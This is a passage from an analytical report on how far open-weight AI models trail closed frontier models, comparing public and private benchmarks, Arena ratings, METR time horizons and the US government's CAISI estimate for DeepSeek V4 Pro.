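A stronger hidden model therefore affects later measurements of the lag, once open models reach its level. This could matter a great deal if recent reports are right. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The report gives no benchmark scores, so nobody can convert "far more powerful" into index points or months of lag.

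If the closed labs did stop releasing their best models, the top score among public closed models would stay at 174, and the published lag would fall to zero once an open model reached that score. That figure would be accurate for anyone choosing among available models, but the closed labs' unreleased models might by then be further ahead than ever.

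## How the lag changes between public and private tests

Open-weight models look about twice as far behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions are unpublished, as on public tests. In May 2026, *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Training on public questions probably explains part of the difference, but the private tests also cover different skills, and some have flaws that make open models look worse than they are. Lags measured in other ways, including by task length, pictures of furniture and human votes, are mostly between 4 and 9 months.

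### The study of 17 benchmarks

The study uses nine public and eight private benchmarks and checks where the scores on each come from. Results are most trustworthy when one independent tester runs every model the same way.

| Source of the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, comparable conditions | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
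| Mostly sound, with a reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
| Largely developers' own figures or outside submissions | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school ones. FictionLiveBench tests how well a model follows a long story, Aider Polyglot tests programming, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

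These benchmarks yield about 110 data points. Each point gives the lag at one score level and is dated by the open model's release. The study draws one smoothed curve through the public points and another through the private ones. Both curves are lowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and both have risen since.

The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so a single faulty test can't have produced the rise in both. But they share models, so a release can affect both curves at once. R1 closed gaps on many tests on the same day, which pulled both curves down at the same point, and a weak year for open releases would push both up. The agreement between the curves is therefore good evidence against a benchmark-specific error, but weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

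The sample is also small, averaging six or seven points per benchmark over about three years, and only the latest points are very informative about the current lag. The study resamples the points to calculate a 90% band around each curve. This band reflects uncertainty from which points happened to be in the sample, but it doesn't account for an error that shifts all of them in the same direction.

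When the study counts only Chinese open models, the results barely change for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then, the Chinese lag was notably longer.

### How the study chose its data points

Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgements about which data points to trust and wrote a justification for each one. These justifications are public, along with the data and code. The human authors overruled Opus only to accept points they thought it had been too cautious about. This made the selection looser, but there is no obvious reason it would make the lag longer or shorter.

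Gaps in testing probably matter more than the judgements about them. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, shortly before the study appeared, and a reader asked what would happen if the model officially scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-2. It would pass several levels at once, with a lag of five months on those that closed models first reached in November 2025 and eight or nine months on the others.

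Ihle replied that he would probably accept such points, at least at the highest levels, and that they could affect the results. He had expected V4 to shorten the lag more than it had so far. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests could therefore fall if testers evaluate more of the models that already exist.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

Several things could separate the two figures. The table shows how each would distort the measured lag.

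| Possible cause | Tests affected | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open developers train towards published questions more than closed ones do | Public | Too short |
| Open developers report their own, favourable scores | Public | Too short |
| Companies that host open models run them badly | Mostly private | Too long |
| OpenAI has access to most FrontierMath problems | Two private | Too long |
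| Closed developers' servers receive the ARC questions | Two private | Too long |
| More closed models get a chance at a lucky first crossing | Both | Too long |

Closed models are also exposed to public tests during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company dropped this programming test because higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test rather than better programming. The problems come from issues that programmers have already resolved in 12 open-source projects, so the solutions are online too.

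Exposure therefore shortens the lag only if open models benefit from it more than closed ones do. They probably do, partly because an open model usually comes out months after the closed model it matches, so test questions and discussions of them have had longer to spread into its training data. SemiAnalysis points out that developers can also build practice tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark. A lab that needs to prove it has caught up has an especially strong reason to do that.

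Scores reported by developers are a smaller problem, though they matter on Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI's data contained almost no Chinese open models for this test, so the study added five scores by hand from public sources and developers' reports. Every open-model crossing on this test comes from those five scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that independent testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported.

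Poor hosting can make the lag look larger on private tests than it is. People who run these tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's servers. They instead use another company that runs the same open model and promises to keep no data, but that company's software may have bugs that make the model perform slightly worse.

A rough calculation suggests that bad hosting can't explain most of the difference. According to Stanford HAI, the best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year, or 2.5 points a month. At that pace, bad hosting would have to lower an open model's score by 7.5 points to turn a six-month lag into nine months. Careful testers compare hosts and would probably notice such a large loss. A subtle fault that lowered the score by two points would add less than a month to the lag.

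Lucky first crossings probably have an even smaller effect. Suppose chance moves a model's score by about three points (one standard deviation). The highest scorer among four equally good models will then land about 3.1 points above its true level on average, and the highest of two about 1.7 points. If a benchmark tested four closed models and two open ones, luck would give the closed side 1.4 extra points. At 2.5 points a month, that would lengthen the lag by about two and a half weeks. The same effect occurs on public tests.

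The exposure of supposedly private questions is harder to dismiss, because it affects four of the eight private benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath. On the ARC puzzles, closed models receive the questions through their developers' own servers, whereas open models usually run on other companies' machines. If closed models benefited from this exposure, they reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag looks longer than it is. The FrontierMath problem concerns only OpenAI's models, so it has less effect where another closed developer reached the same score at about the same time.

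The earlier comparison of o1-preview and R1 uses only tests with independent, comparable scores and no known exposure of private questions. R1 beat o1-preview on two public mathematics tests, but even R1's May update scored lower than o1-preview on the private tests SimpleBench and WeirdML. Exposed private questions and developers' own scores therefore can't explain the whole difference between public and private tests.

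The same pattern lasted longer on WeirdML. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on this benchmark. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek, but no open model had matched the advance o1 made.

### Different tests or different skills?

DeepSeek's intensive training of R1 on problems with checkable answers could also explain the model's mixed results. Such training helps much more with competition mathematics than with SimpleBench's trick questions. Open models could do worse on the private tests because those tests cover their weaker skills, even if nobody had trained on the public questions.

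The study can't separate the two explanations. It sorts 16 of the benchmarks into four categories and finds a clearly longer lag only in reasoning. But all three reasoning benchmarks are private, which the study gives as the more likely cause of the longer lag.

Comparing public and private tests within one subject would help, but in mathematics the private FrontierMath is so much harder than the public GSM8K and MATH Level 5 that difficulty could explain any difference in lag. A better design would split a new benchmark at random, publish one half, and keep the other secret. If open models then caught up sooner on the published half, training towards the questions would be the only plausible explanation.

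Even when a test's questions are private, developers can train their models on that type of question. The study speculates that the lag in real work is probably longer than 8 to 10 months, because developers train on tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Closed labs have more business customers, whose feedback helps with tasks that are harder to check.

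Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit this idea. In figures Mozilla collected, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, half a point below OpenAI's Sol. On GDPval-AA v2, which tests professional knowledge work, it trails Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, Fable 5 should win about 63% of direct comparisons. However, most of these figures come from the models' developers. The gap on knowledge work also doesn't show how many months open models need to close it.

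Closed models can also disappoint in real use. Interconnects cites Google's Gemini 3, which had very high benchmark scores but was largely irrelevant among the tools people use for longer tasks. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass the level that the open model Kimi K2.6 later reached. If Gemini 3 Pro's scores overstate its usefulness, the index dates closed models' arrival at that level of usefulness too early and so overstates the lag there. A longer lag in real work is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

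### Benchmarks and their eras

All these comparisons depend on tests that eventually stop being informative. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Interconnects observes that the topics people test change every 12 to 18 months.

SemiAnalysis advises against using one set of benchmarks to measure the whole history of the lag. Benchmarks are designed to distinguish between the models of their time. Developers then work on improving their scores until nearly every leading model does well, and people lose interest in the benchmark.

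For its first era, from 2022 to 2024, SemiAnalysis used GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval (short programming problems) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). It set the era's best result to 100, rescaled the others to match, and gave the four tests equal weight.

| Model | Open or closed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Open | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 86 |
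| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 95.5 |

In mid-2023, Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was 1.4 points behind GPT-4o, and SemiAnalysis counts this as a match.

But GPT-4o was no longer the best closed model, because OpenAI had released o1-preview in September. Even R1, which came out a month after V3, started 12.1 points behind it on the harder tests that SemiAnalysis uses for the reasoning era. So at the start of 2025, open models had almost caught up on the old tests but were clearly behind on the new ones.

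SemiAnalysis rescales the scores for each era, so the points aren't comparable between eras. The order in which models pass one another is more informative, but it also depends on the tests. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index 71 days after GPT-4o's release, but it is nearly ten points below GPT-4o in the table. By SemiAnalysis' measure, no open model passed GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release.

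Faulty questions make high scores on an old benchmark even less useful for comparing models. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of GSM8K questions are invalid, but this is probably a misreading. The chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that 42% of the fifty most suspicious questions were invalid. Models score well above 90% on GSM8K, which would hardly be possible if nearly half the questions were faulty. Still, even a few faulty questions matter when only a few points separate the models.

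Changes in the mix of benchmarks could also explain part of the 17-benchmark study's finding that the lag has grown since R1. Once open models have passed every useful score on MMLU or GSM8K, those tests produce no more data points. More recent points have to come from newer, harder tests, which often measure whatever closed labs have just learned to do. Following the same benchmarks throughout would avoid this problem, but by 2026 few benchmarks from 2023 still separate the best models.

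Choosing new tests for each era has its own weakness, because an analyst who drew the boundaries elsewhere or included different skills could get different catch-up times. SemiAnalysis relied on "personal taste and popularity", and it chose its eras knowing which models had turned out to matter. Its testing is otherwise careful. It ran most of the benchmarks itself, served open models with software from the time of their release, and favoured newer tests for the current era to limit memorization.

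SemiAnalysis has since chosen subjects even more deliberately for its benchmark, GDPx. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. SemiAnalysis left out government and real estate because it wanted to test work where the most capable models are worth their price. Closed models are also most likely to keep a lead in that work, so a lag on GDPx would not describe the economy as a whole.

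### How long a task can models handle?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can do, a scale with no fixed maximum in principle. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models trail by about 4.4 months. It gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for the horizons of open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, with closed horizons 1.74 times as long at present. The lag depends on how long *closed* models took to grow by that factor, so the closed doubling time is the right one to use:

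$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

Using 3.9 months instead would give a lag of 3.1 months, so Mozilla's labels and its result agree.

The two doubling times also imply that open models will overtake closed ones. The current ratio is 0.8 doublings, and open models gain on closed ones by

$$\frac{1}{3.9} - \frac{1}{5.5} \approx 0.075 \text{ doublings a month,}$$

so they would draw level in about eleven months. This is a good reason to distrust the fit, since the other evidence gives no sign that open models are about to take the lead.

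METR has tested few open models, so any trend for them is fragile. According to a reader of the 17-benchmark study, the last Chinese model METR had evaluated was the November 2025 version of Kimi K2. Its 50% horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That implies a lag of eight to nine months, roughly twice Mozilla's figure and similar to the lags on the other private tests.

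Mozilla's ratio also fits poorly with that result. Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. Dividing that by 1.74 gives almost seven hours for open models at the time. At Mozilla's doubling time, Kimi K2's 58 minutes would have grown to only about 100 minutes by then. METR has changed its method since it tested Kimi K2, and newer open models may have improved faster than the trend, but these factors probably don't explain a fourfold difference. The lag of eight to nine months is based on one pair of models, but it is probably the better estimate for late 2025.

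Mozilla also claims that either an open or a closed model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours and that neither does on tasks over twelve. A 50% horizon doesn't support this, because a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails about half the tasks of that length and succeeds at some longer ones. Kimi K2's horizon falls from 58 minutes to 15 when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

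Measuring the longest tasks is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Furniture and floor plans

Most benchmarks in this debate consist of text. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests that AI is weaker at visual and spatial reasoning. It describes an informal test in which Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of some IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked them to identify the step in which each part first appears.

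Epoch AI later developed a larger furniture test with 60 photos from three builds. A model must compare a photo with the correct assembly and find the mistake, such as a bracket facing the wrong way, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open-weight lag at about seven months.

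With only 60 photos, that figure is approximate. Chance alone gives a score near 80% a standard error of about five points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{60}} \approx 0.05$$

The best closed score rose by 52 points in ten months, or about five points a month, so ordinary luck in one model's score can change the measured lag by a month.

DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-written news brief, concludes from the furniture assembly test that open models are especially weak at understanding pictures, and names Kimi K3 as the open model seven months behind. That lag is clearly longer than Kimi K3's lag on Epoch AI's general index only if Epoch AI counted the seven months from the model's release and not from the date of the results. On the general index, Kimi K3 was 133 days (4.4 months) behind on its release day in July and 202 days (6.6 months) behind by 23 September, when the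 furniture results came out.

Kimi K3 appears to trail closed models by less on another spatial test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photos, for 50 apartments in a row. Kimi K3 ranks 20th of 34 AI models, far below Gemini 4 Carbon, which equals the human score of 0.586. But many of the models above it are newer. Kimi K3 ranks just ahead of GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so closed models probably passed its level less than four and a half months before its release. The evidence for a special weakness in visual reasoning is therefore thin.

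### What human voters prefer

The distinction between public and private tests doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, because its visitors write their own questions. In Stanford HAI's ratings, the best closed model's lead shrank almost to zero and then grew again. The last column shows the share of votes that the standard Elo formula predicts for the closed model, given each lead.

| Date | Best open model | Closed lead in points | Expected share of votes for the closed model |
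|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |

In Stanford HAI's comparison of American and Chinese models, the gap in voters' preferences was smallest in February 2025, when the open-weight model R1 was only five points behind o1, the top American model. This is slightly later than HAI's own description, in which the gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. The February date fits the 17-benchmark study, which also finds the smallest lag around R1's release.

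Stanford HAI also gives the March 2026 lead as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another. Both are arithmetically correct, since 49 points are 3.4% of GLM-5's rating and 3.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Neither means much, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the percentages without changing the predicted votes.

The top closed rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, GLM-5's 49-point gap equals a lag of roughly six and a half months, slightly longer than the lag on public benchmarks and shorter than the lag on private ones.

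Arena ratings probably understate differences on hard work, because many voters ask easy questions that good and excellent models answer similarly. Developers can also adapt to the site. Stanford HAI cites an analysis that argues some developers can try out several versions of a model before publishing one, and shows that training on extra Arena data improves results on tests derived from that data.

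That could favour open or closed models. Closed developers may have better access to such data, which would lengthen the lag, but the best-known accusation is about an open model, Meta's Llama 4. Critics said Meta used specially tuned versions to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

*Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, July 2026) reviews three years of overall Arena ratings and finds that open models repeatedly caught up with the best closed models but never moved materially ahead.

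## The US government's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, estimated that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It judged the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, and other testers' results range from two months to more than seven. Much of the disagreement comes from three of CAISI's nine tests.

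### Nine tests in five fields

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The last row is CAISI's combined score.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
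| Natural science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI considers both PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 free of contamination.

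V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and trailed it by one point on GPQA Diamond. It fell far behind on only three, by 14 points in hacking, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

### How the scores became eight months

CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the item response formula that Epoch AI uses. This version assigns a difficulty to each task instead of each benchmark. It has no slope, which amounts to assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI then converted the capabilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, so its odds are $10^{199/400} \approx 3.1$ times as high. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

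The five fields have equal weight, and the benchmarks within a field share its weight equally. If CAISI applied these weights to the nine tests in the table, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 count for 20% each and PortBench for 10%, so V4's three weak tests make up half the total. The mathematics tests make up another 20%, but they barely affect the gaps between the models because all four models score at least 90%. If V4 had matched Opus 4.6 on just the three weak tests, the two models would have had roughly equal overall results. The lag would then have been under three months, since Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February and V4 on 24 April.

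The match with GPT-5 is hard to see in the individual scores. GPT-5 is not in the table, but CAISI had published results for it in December 2025, in an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. V4 does better on all four tests that appear in both evaluations:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |
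| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

V4 is probably ahead of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2 as well, because closed models first reached about 40% there in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. Unless CAISI has changed its set-up a great deal, GPT-5 must have offset V4's leads mainly by scoring higher in hacking and perhaps on PortBench. In the December evaluation, GPT-5 solved 74% of Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, while the best Chinese models solved 40%. V4 therefore probably trails by less than eight months in science and mathematics.

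CAISI reports a margin of error of 28 points either way for V4's combined score. If GPT-5 scores about 800, American models gained roughly 33 points a month between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so the margin equals less than a month of progress. But it covers only chance variation in the results, and a different choice of tests could easily change the estimated lag by several months.

CAISI also charted the combined scores of American and Chinese models over time, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and drew a straight line through each country's record-setting models. CAISI says the American line tends to lead by roughly eight months. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) interpret the same chart as showing a widening gap.

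CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of about six months, with the open model GLM-5.2, from 16 June, about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. But this assessment leaves out ARC-AGI-2, and so the whole field of abstract reasoning. Leaving it out would probably have shortened V4's lag too, so the difference doesn't show that Chinese developers gained two months in eight weeks. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4.

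### DeepSeek's own figures

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek puts V4 slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning and concludes that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old. CAISI contrasts its own result with a lag of about two months, but that figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's benchmark scores, which it considers about level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

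Only two benchmarks appear in both evaluations:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro, DeepSeek's figure | V4 Pro, CAISI's figure | Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's figure | Opus 4.6, CAISI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90% | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.6% | 74% | 80.8% | 79% |

DeepSeek's and CAISI's results agree on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair real software, V4 is level with Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's report but five points behind it in CAISI's. CAISI's later assessment gives V4's score on this test a standard error of 2.8 points, so the gap with Opus 4.6 could be chance. The seven-point difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 is harder to attribute to chance.

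A likelier cause is how long each tester let the model work. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of up to 512,000 tokens. CAISI set a budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens, which counts everything the model rereads at 2%. An agent that took 500 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens would read 50 million tokens, which would count as 1 million, twice the budget. Most repairs need far fewer steps, but the limit could stop a model on the longest ones. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', and names token budgets as one probable reason.

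DeepSeek's choice of models for comparison also made V4 look closer to the frontier. Handy AI's *Model Drop* notes that DeepSeek compared V4 with Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.7 had been out for a week. Opus 4.7 scores 87.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, seven points above DeepSeek's figure for V4, so including it would have increased the score gap, though not the time lag.

CAISI argues that V4 does better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report than on others. As evidence, CAISI's chart shows tests that DeepSeek does not report and on which V4 trails. But DeepSeek does not report seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of those seven. V4 is weak on particular kinds of task, and DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks explains only part of the disagreement.

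### Objections to the tests

Brand and Lambert trace the large difference in combined scores to the same three tests and question two of the results. V4 attempted only some of the hacking puzzles, and CAISI hasn't published how many. It used its statistical model to estimate V4's score on the full set. If CAISI picked the puzzles at random, the smaller sample makes the score less certain but doesn't bias it against V4. The benchmark is public, so anyone with enough computing power could test V4 on the rest.

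The objection to ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. CAISI scores the test differently from its creators, who report 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. Both figures are about six points above CAISI's, so CAISI's method seems to lower every model's score by a similar amount. That can't explain V4's 17-point gap behind Opus 4.6.

More broadly, Brand and Lambert object that CAISI runs every model in the same simple program, while developers train models to work inside richer ones such as Claude Code. This could greatly affect the absolute scores, but it's less clear that it hurts V4 in particular, since DeepSeek also tested V4's coding with only a command line and a file editor. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench in CAISI's simple program. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

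The statistical method also has limits. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that its standard tools come from human testing, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions. CAISI had 35 models. Leaving out the slopes helps because there are fewer quantities to estimate, but when models take the same tasks, a model's capability then depends only on the weighted number of tasks it solves.

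Poor hosting may make open models look worse on some private tests, but it is a smaller concern here because CAISI downloaded V4's weights and ran them on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a check that would catch a general hosting fault but might miss one that appears only when the model uses tools over many steps, as it does in PortBench and the hacking puzzles.

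### Unpublished questions

Outsiders can't check PortBench because they can't see its tasks, though CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description. But secrecy also makes the test more useful, because it is harder to train a model on hidden tasks. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems and solutions are online, and by 16 on PortBench. It trails GPT-5.5 by 7 and 34 points. Training on material close to the public test would produce this pattern. The difference between the tasks might also explain it, since PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, which is probably a longer job than fixing one fault, as in SWE-Bench Verified.

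The 17-benchmark study, by independent researchers, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests, which fits CAISI's figure well. The two results aren't entirely separate evidence, since both use ARC-AGI-2.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, but V4 did badly on it. The company Vals AI runs private tests covering finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 ranked third on them, behind two Claude models, according to the company blog Gradient. This shows that an open model can do well on questions its developer hasn't seen, but it doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate, because Kimi K3 is newer than V4.

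### A government judging a rival's model

CAISI has reasons to favour American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also works with the companies whose models it uses for comparison. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Google, Microsoft and xAI.

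CAISI's independence came under more pressure in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that the administration stopped it from publishing assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the June decision as a pause while officials implemented a new executive order. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

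None of this shows that anyone altered the result for V4, and several details suggest otherwise. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It reported that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas its September 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one. Its later estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 was also less favorable to American companies than the eight months for V4.

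Outside bodies can also check the estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of V4, and in July 2026 it evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If political bias entered the V4 estimate, it most likely did so through the choice of fields. Hacking gets a fifth of the weight, which makes sense for a government worried about security but is more than most users of a language model would give it.

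### A US–China lag and a closed–open lag

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones. The lag between Chinese and American models equals the lag between open and closed models when the best public model in the world is American and closed, and the best Chinese model is also the best open-weight model.

That was not the case in July 2024, when the best open model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was only one to two and a half months behind closed models on its release day, but because it was American, it didn't shorten China's lag. If an American company released the best open model again, CAISI's figure would stay the same even though anyone could download a better model than before. OpenAI's gpt-oss didn't stay the best open model for long. In CAISI's tests in late 2025, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven of eight benchmarks.

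Alibaba keeps its best models closed. If one of them overtook every Chinese open model, the US–China lag would shrink, but the closed–open lag would stay the same.

For GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the two comparisons coincide, since CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model at its release. They coincide only approximately for V4. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier and led the open models on Epoch AI's index until at least late May. If Kimi K2.6 would also have beaten V4 on CAISI's tests, open models' lag behind closed ones was shorter than eight months.

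### Five lags for one model

Two sources besides CAISI and DeepSeek give a lag for V4. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from Britain's AISI.

| Measurement | Closed model at about V4's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | Slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3–6 months |
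| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

These figures are for the preview version from April. DeepSeek has since released an update that scores 42.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 37.7%, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

Every lag in the table except DeepSeek's looser estimate runs from a closed model's release to V4's, so the differences come from the tests. The Artificial Analysis index includes GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, all of which DeepSeek also reported. *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts from Sonnet 4.6 as the earliest closed model at V4's level. Opus 4.6 came out twelve days before Sonnet 4.6, so V4 must have outscored it. But on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4.

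The two British figures differ because the narrow tasks each test a specific hacking skill, while the simulated networks require a long chain of steps. The figure of more than seven months is a minimum because V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether V4 stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

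CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag averages over strengths and weaknesses that the other measurements partly separate. V4 is at or near Opus 4.6's level in science and contest mathematics, which agrees with the short lag on the Artificial Analysis index. It is much weaker at hacking and at rewriting whole programs. Those tasks require a model to work through many steps without help, as do AISI's simulated networks.

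## The forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026

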